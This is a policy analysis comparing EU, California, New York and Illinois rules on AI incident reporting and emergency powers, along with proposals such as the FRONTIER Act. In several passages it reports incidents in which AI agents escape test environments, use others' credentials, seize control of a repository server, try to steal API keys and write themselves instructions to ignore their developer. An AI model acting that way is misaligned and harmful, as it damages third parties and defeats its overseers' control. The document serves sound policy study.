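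New York's emergency law suits an AI incident better than California's. *Natural and man-made disasters; policy; definitions* includes a "cyber event" in its definition of a disaster, so officials don't have to decide whether an AI agent can commit terrorism. The definition also covers an "imminent, impending or urgent threat" of widespread or severe harm. The incident could therefore qualify while the agent was still moving through hospital networks, before it had interfered with a pump.

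Under *State Declaration of Disaster Emergency* (2022), New York's governor "shall" declare an emergency after finding that a disaster has occurred or may be imminent and that local governments cannot respond adequately. This is a weaker obligation than "shall" suggests, because the governor makes the finding. The governor must also request federal assistance when a disaster is beyond the state's capabilities, and the legislature can end the emergency at any time by a resolution of both houses.

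In New York, if the governor, the lieutenant governor and the commission's chair are all incapacitated or out of contact, the director of the state's emergency management office can direct state agencies. The director is followed by a list of substitutes that includes the head of the state police and the state fire administrator. The list does not include the superintendent of financial services, whose department holds the AI report.

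### The EU: coordination instead of command

Each EU member state has its own emergency powers and the main responsibility for responding. No EU institution can declare an emergency in the way a US governor can, but the EU can coordinate, chiefly through the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), which brings governments and EU institutions together at political level.

| Step in the EU | Status in law |
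|---|---|
| A national authority tells the Commission about an incident with a high-risk system | Required immediately, though hardly any such reports are due before December 2027 |
| The AI Office tells the EU's crisis bodies about an incident with a general-purpose model | Absent |
| EU officials start the IPCR's information-sharing mode | Permitted |
| The Council Presidency activates the IPCR in full | Permitted, but required if a member state has invoked the solidarity clause |

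The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018) defines a crisis as a situation with such a wide impact or political significance that it needs a timely response at EU political level. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and an AI agent injuring hospital patients in several countries would surely meet it. An incident that hurt nobody could also qualify if governments were alarmed enough.

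The Presidency of the Council, which rotates among member states every six months, decides whether to activate the IPCR. Any member state may invite it to do so. The lighter, information-sharing mode can also begin by agreement between the Council's secretariat, the Commission's services and the EU's diplomatic service, in consultation with the Presidency. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this is its best route. But its staff would have to decide to use it, since Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act mention neither the IPCR nor the EU's cyber crisis network.

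The solidarity clause, a treaty provision that a member state can invoke after a terrorist attack or a disaster, is the nearest the EU comes to an automatic trigger. When a state invokes it, the Presidency must immediately activate the IPCR in full. A government has to invoke the clause, so a company's report cannot start the process by itself.

Activation also brings in a 24-hour contact point run by the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre. In full mode, officials prepare proposals for the Council to decide on. These steps do not shut down an AI model. The EU first activated the arrangements in October 2015, for the refugee and migration crisis, and has since used them to practise its response to major cyberattacks.

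For the hospital attack, the cyber route would probably be faster. EU-CyCLONe is a network of national cyber crisis authorities that links technical teams with political leaders. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) gives it a central role in a "large-scale cybersecurity incident", which either exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. If the agent reached only German hospitals, the main question would be whether the attack exceeded Germany's capacity to respond. If it spread to Austria, the impact on two member states would probably be enough to qualify.

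A German hospital that falls under NIS2 must warn the national authorities within 24 hours. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives information about significant cross-border incidents and is also the secretariat of the crisis network EU-CyCLONe. The hospital's report therefore has a path to the network, unlike the developer's report. This is unfortunate because the hospital knows that its pumps are failing, while the developer knows which model is responsible and perhaps how to stop it.

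The Commission is well placed to connect the authority that receives incident reports with those who can declare an emergency. It houses the AI Office, and it is a full member of EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services covered by NIS2. The Council's blueprint also recommends that the network receive operational information from individual sectors. But the recommendation is not binding, so the connection still depends on someone at the AI Office choosing to contact the network.

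### Sharing across borders

Federal officials would probably hear from California about the attack quite soon. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre must work closely with the US Department of Homeland Security, including by sharing cyber threat information from private companies. The FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard have representatives in the centre.

A newer rule could work against this. By 1 January 2027, the centre must write an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* with mandatory ways for companies that sell AI services to the state to share information about potential threats and vulnerabilities in those services. Because this sharing doesn't depend on someone being injured, the state could learn of some problems earlier than it does under SB 53. However, the centre may pass on the information it receives this way about cyber threats and defences only to approved state employees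 and contractors. Read literally, that would stop the centre from telling its own FBI representative. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, but a cautious state lawyer might insist on the literal reading.

New York's office can share more widely, with "other governmental entities", a term that includes federal agencies and arguably foreign ones. Arnold and Llerena criticise the tighter limits that some states, such as Illinois, put on sharing companies' assessments of their in-house models. They expect the federal government to take the lead on serious threats to national security, since states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so. If they are right, an assessment that only a state agency can read will not reach the government that needs to act on it. These assessments may describe weaknesses an attacker could use, which is a reason to choose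 recipients carefully but not to exclude the federal government.

Article 78 of the AI Act is the main rule on sharing information between the EU and the United States. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. As Arnold and Llerena note, Article 78(5) allows exchanges with countries outside the EU that have confidentiality agreements with the Commission and member states. Such an agreement takes time to negotiate, so it needs to be in place before an emergency. Article 78 also does not stop authorities from issuing warnings, so the AI Office could tell American officials that a certain model was attacking hospitals, even if it could not give them the developer's report.

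Under the IPCR, the Presidency can also invite representatives of non-EU countries to crisis meetings, and the committee of member states' ambassadors can give those countries access to the EU's analytical reports on a specific crisis. Member states may still withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

Getting information from California to Europe is harder. SB 53 lists the federal government among the possible recipients of a report but no foreign government. If the developer in the example had reported only to Cal OES, perhaps because it thought the EU's rules did not cover its model, Cal OES would have to choose to tell the federal government, which would then have to choose to tell the German government. German hospitals might well work out what was happening before the information reached their government by this route.

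### The five sets of rules compared

The table covers reports under the AI laws only. It leaves out general emergency powers and the reports that victims make under NIS2.

| Question | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What event counts? | Four kinds of actual harm | The same four harms, and arguably any serious cybersecurity breach | Three kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
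| Whose knowledge starts the clock? | The provider's, or possibly the deployer's | The developer's awareness that its model was involved | The developer's discovery | The developer's reasonable belief or determination | The developer's reasonable belief |
| How long does it run? | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the voluntary Code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
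| Who receives the report? | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES | The DFS office | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| What can that body order? | Recall, withdrawal or a sales ban | Information and access to the model, and possibly interim measures | Nothing | Nothing during an incident | Nothing, though the attorney general can sue for penalties |
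| Whom must it tell? | The Commission, immediately | Nobody outside the Commission | Nobody, apart from a yearly summary | Nobody, apart from a yearly summary | Nobody |

*The 24-hour notices in the three states go to an authority that the developer chooses.*

The authorities with the strongest powers are mostly not the ones notified fastest. The governors of California and New York have the broadest powers, which they can use against a threat that has not yet hurt anyone. Among the bodies that receive AI incident reports, those in the EU can order the most, but they may wait up to 15 days for a first report. New York's 72-hour report goes to a financial regulator that cannot order anything during an incident. Of the three states, California has the shortest path from the office that receives reports to the governor, but the longest general reporting deadline.

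Illinois comes closest to connecting the authority that receives reports with those who can declare an emergency. Its emergency managers receive the report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but SB 315 gives them no power over the developer. The notice for imminent danger is due within 24 hours, but it could go to a local police station. In the EU, the quickest route to crisis managers starts with the victim of an attack, who may not know that an AI company's model is behind it. None of the five regimes requires anyone to consider declaring an emergency when a developer's report arrives.

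## Proposals to make the duties work as triggers

Most of the proposals for better triggers appeared within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and two of them include most of the suggested changes. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), listed changes to the state laws that would trigger reports before anyone gets hurt. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would create a federal reporting duty and an emergency power to suspend a model, but it would displace the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois.

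### Reporting before the harm

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. But a company can argue for weeks about whether it lost control, so they prefer a broader test of whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

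An engineer handling an incident in the middle of the night can't easily apply this test. A company could also say that it had expected the behaviour, which becomes more plausible as more escapes are reported in the news. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will become less worth reporting once people understand them, and they want an agency to revise the list by rule. Engineers would then have a concrete list to use, provided the agency kept it current.

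The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses California's four categories of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would therefore count, as would any loss of control. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, as in Illinois. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. They would apply to every frontier developer, whereas California's apply only to large ones.

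A separate House bill of 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such reports could help officials prepare, but officials could not use them to decide when to act, because they would describe what a model can do rather than something that has happened.

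Arnold and Llerena also want the laws to focus more on models that companies use only internally. They expect developers to use their best models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The FRONTIER Act would cover these models because, like the state laws, it defines a frontier model by its training compute. The EU would gain more from this change, since Article 55 may not cover these models at all.

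Companies can fairly object that reports on unreleased models would expose their research plans and take up researchers' time. Arnold and Llerena respond by proposing periodic reporting, which METR has also favoured because it removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. Periodic reporting would work well for risk summaries but can't replace incident reports, because a government would need to know about an escaped agent before the end of the quarter.

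### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, ten days before California's legislative session ended, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI lab to do so. Others had already called for mandatory disclosure of serious AI incidents, including Representative Greg Casar on 22 July (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, 2026) and Hugging Face's chief executive on 3 August.

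OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that organisation's confidential data. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This wording is much better than SB 53's for early warning because "could" covers attacks that injure no one or even fail. A duty to monitor would also address slow detection, which none of the current reporting deadlines can fix. But OpenAI's request is clearer about monitoring models than about reporting what the company finds to the state. Unless California also widened its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in within an hour and still not have to report it.

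Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and policies could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says its new safeguards have required a lot of engineering work and delayed research.

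This suspicion has some basis, but the effect would be small at first because SB 53's reporting duty applies only above its compute threshold, which few start-ups can afford to reach. The cost to smaller rivals would become serious if California later lowered the threshold. Kimura also thinks the protections may be needed even if they help OpenAI.

A stronger criticism concerns OpenAI's consistency. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was also sceptical of OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

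### Which incidents would the new wording have caught?

The table applies the FRONTIER Act's definition to the main incidents of 2026. The last column applies OpenAI's wording instead, assuming that California would require companies to report such conduct as well as monitor for it.

| Incident in 2026 | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Arguably, as a loss of control | Probably, because the agents tried to steal API keys |
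| Agents at OpenAI reach the internet and use strangers' Hugging Face credentials, late May | Probably | Arguably |
| The German wiki, May and June | Arguably | Doubtful, because a public wiki holds little confidential information |
| Agents take control of Artifactory, late June | Very probably | No, because OpenAI ran the system itself |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Doubtful, because the models were doing the exercise they had been set | Yes, if the model was large enough |

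The Artifactory entry matters most. OpenAI knew by 5 July that somebody had taken administrator control of the program. If its staff also had enough evidence by then to believe the agents were responsible, a report under the FRONTIER Act would have been due by 8 July, three days before the first command on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and an official who read the report on the 8th could have asked whether that was safe, although nobody can know whether the question would have changed anything.

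OpenAI's wording would not have provided this chance because it covers only attacks on third parties. It is better suited to Anthropic's intrusions, where the models attacked real companies by mistake. A good law would cover both a model that breaks its developer's controls and one that breaks into somebody else's systems.

Neither proposal would have helped much with RubyGems if OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved, since no reporting period would have started. The FRONTIER Act also does not define "loss of control" or include the term among the subjects on which it authorises regulations. Lawyers could therefore dispute each "probably" in the Act's column. The simplest fix would be to list recognisable events, such as an agent obtaining credentials that its developer did not give it, or continuing after a command to stop.

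### Powers to ask questions and duties to pass on the answers

After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials needed to know: how hard it had been to escape the test environment, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it had alerted the affected companies. The four facts SB 53 requires in a report cover none of this. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend powers to set by rule what a report must contain and to investigate when the report is not enough.

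The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security add to the required contents of incident reports, but its reporting section would not let that official demand an agent's logs. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act if smaller models became as dangerous as today's largest.

Rulemaking is slow, and a new administration can reverse its predecessor's rules. Investigations also need staff who can make sense of thousands of agent transcripts, and a state emergency office has few such people. Arnold and Llerena suggest relying partly on outside auditors. That could improve on METR's investigation, because an auditor working under a statute would not need OpenAI's agreement on what to examine.

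They also want agencies to share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. These reports could leak, and attackers could use a detailed report on an unfixed weakness as a guide. A law can reduce that risk by separating the warning from the report. For example, a hospital needs to know which connection to close, but it doesn't need the developer's account of how its model found the way in.

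Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, but the reporting section does not mention state emergency managers. This is a strange choice, because attorneys general are well placed to sue a company after an incident but do not run emergency operations centres.

### Fixing the government's response in advance

Additional information works as a trigger only if someone is required to act on it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring this than any current law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. If the organisation determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then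 consider an emergency order.

Such an order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. It would come in two forms:

- A *provisional order* would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too close.
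- A *final order* would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. This power would cover an internal model on a server in California, which an EU withdrawal would not.

The design gets the thresholds for reporting and suspension roughly right. A company would report any loss of control, while the Secretary could suspend a model only if it threatened at least the bill's catastrophic level of harm, which uses the same figures as SB 53. But the bill does not connect incident reports to suspension. The process starts with the verifier's referral rather than the company's report. The Under Secretary would have to review each report, with no deadline and no duty to pass it to the Secretary.

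A legislature could close this gap by requiring a modest action in response to each kind of report. For instance, a report of stolen weights could require the agency to alert other frontier developers and CISA within a day. A report that an escaped agent was still active could require it to call the state's emergency managers within the hour. The governor would still decide whether to declare an emergency. The agency could sort reports using the scheme that Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested, which has the categories "escalate", "alert" and "discard".

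The best objection is that companies would learn which words trigger which response and use different ones. A company might write that it is "continuing to assess" an agent's activity instead of reporting that the agent is "still active". A fixed response could also be wrong for an incident that nobody foresaw. Both problems are smaller if the compulsory step is minor, such as a phone call, because companies have little reason to avoid it and officials lose little if it proves unnecessary. Automatic suspension of a model would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

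Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that its emergency order would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from conflicting orders, but if the Secretary of Commerce hesitated, no other department could step in on those grounds.

### What companies might do without a law

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own targets for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

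| Track | OpenAI's target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number |

If the days are counted from the choice of track, a case that OpenAI assigned to a track on Wednesday 16 September would become public by Thursday 24 September on the first track, or by Friday 2 October on the second.

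The third track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties, so attacks like those on Hugging Face and RubyGems would probably have no deadline. Yet these are the incidents other companies most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations may delay the details.

The targets are still useful for learning. OpenAI published six incidents with them. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. Another model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing similar text. No current law clearly required the company to disclose any of this, and most of it would probably fall outside the FRONTIER Act too. Under OpenAI's procedure, employees who disagree with a decision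 to keep an incident private can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' AI safety laws, called for an industry-wide "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. The companies would negotiate it together and third parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers proposed it because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they did not present it as a replacement for government action.

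Such a pact could make incidents trigger action by the companies themselves, for example by committing all of them to pause a type of test after a serious escape. But the least cautious company has the most to gain by staying out. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" An agreement among competitors to slow down could also raise antitrust problems.

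### Would more reports make things worse?

Wider definitions would produce more reports, and the offices that receive them are small, but the 2026 record suggests they could handle the volume. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly a dozen publicly known incidents, and Meta has disclosed a few more. Even if the true number were ten times higher, an office would receive two or three reports a week. That estimate assumes the definition excludes routine alerts, and it would be far too low if companies reported everything to protect themselves.

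Offices would still have to sort the incident reports they received. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, counts this sorting among California's early design choices. It also says California will need to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Offices need that information because they cannot sort a report that contains only a date and a short statement. They could do most of the sorting by asking whether the incident is continuing and whether the same thing could happen to somebody else.

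Companies have better reason to worry that a report will become evidence against them. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Huo reported. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse, because attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could also sue for penalties under it.

In CIRCIA, Congress found a reasonable compromise for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The law bars courts from receiving a company's report as evidence but does not protect the underlying facts, so a prosecutor can still obtain the logs and question the engineers. AI laws could copy this, at least for the first notice, which a company has to write before it knows much. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That would suit near misses, but an official can't respond to an emergency without knowing whose model is involved.

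A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that arises only from a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid the duty by doing a poor one, or none, so they propose setting minimum requirements. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would serve the same purpose, and California would get much more from wider reporting if it also adopted that duty. Otherwise, a company that searches its logs, as Anthropic did in July, will have more to report and get more bad publicity than one that doesn't.

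False alarms do the most damage when the response is drastic. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed, and a developer could get an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company might still lose weeks of work to a mistaken suspension, whereas a mistaken phone call would do almost no harm. That is a good reason to set a low threshold for calling a developer and a high one for issuing an order.

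### What has become law so far

None of these changes had become law by 6 December 2026. OpenAI's request reached California's legislature too late for careful consideration, and SB 53 still has its original definition of a critical safety incident. A new session opens on 7 December. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

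The FRONTIER Act has also made little progress. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced and had done nothing more by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI models and pressed for a committee vote that month (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

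The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by the same two lead sponsors, and puts one part of that draft into legislative text, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on fewer subjects, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

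The sponsors' summary says the block would stop states from imposing "new" obligations, but it also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the block's targets. If the block removed those laws' reporting duties, emergency managers in California and Illinois would no longer receive incident reports directly from developers. The federal definition is wider than California's and the federal deadline is shorter, so the reports might well be better. But they would go to an office in the Department of Commerce, and the reporting section would not require that office to tell the governor of the affected state.

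The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's block on state laws does not depend on the federal duties surviving. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, perhaps because they forced companies to speak, the block could remain with nothing to replace those rules. According to the post, one extra sentence in the bill would fix this.

The White House has also tried to displace state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The FRONTIER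 Act is therefore a more serious threat to state reporting duties than the order, and also the best chance of a stronger federal duty.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expects the opportunity early in 2027, when the new Congress arrives. Londono (2026) agrees that many members of that Congress want to regulate AI, but notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will probably have to start again. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January.
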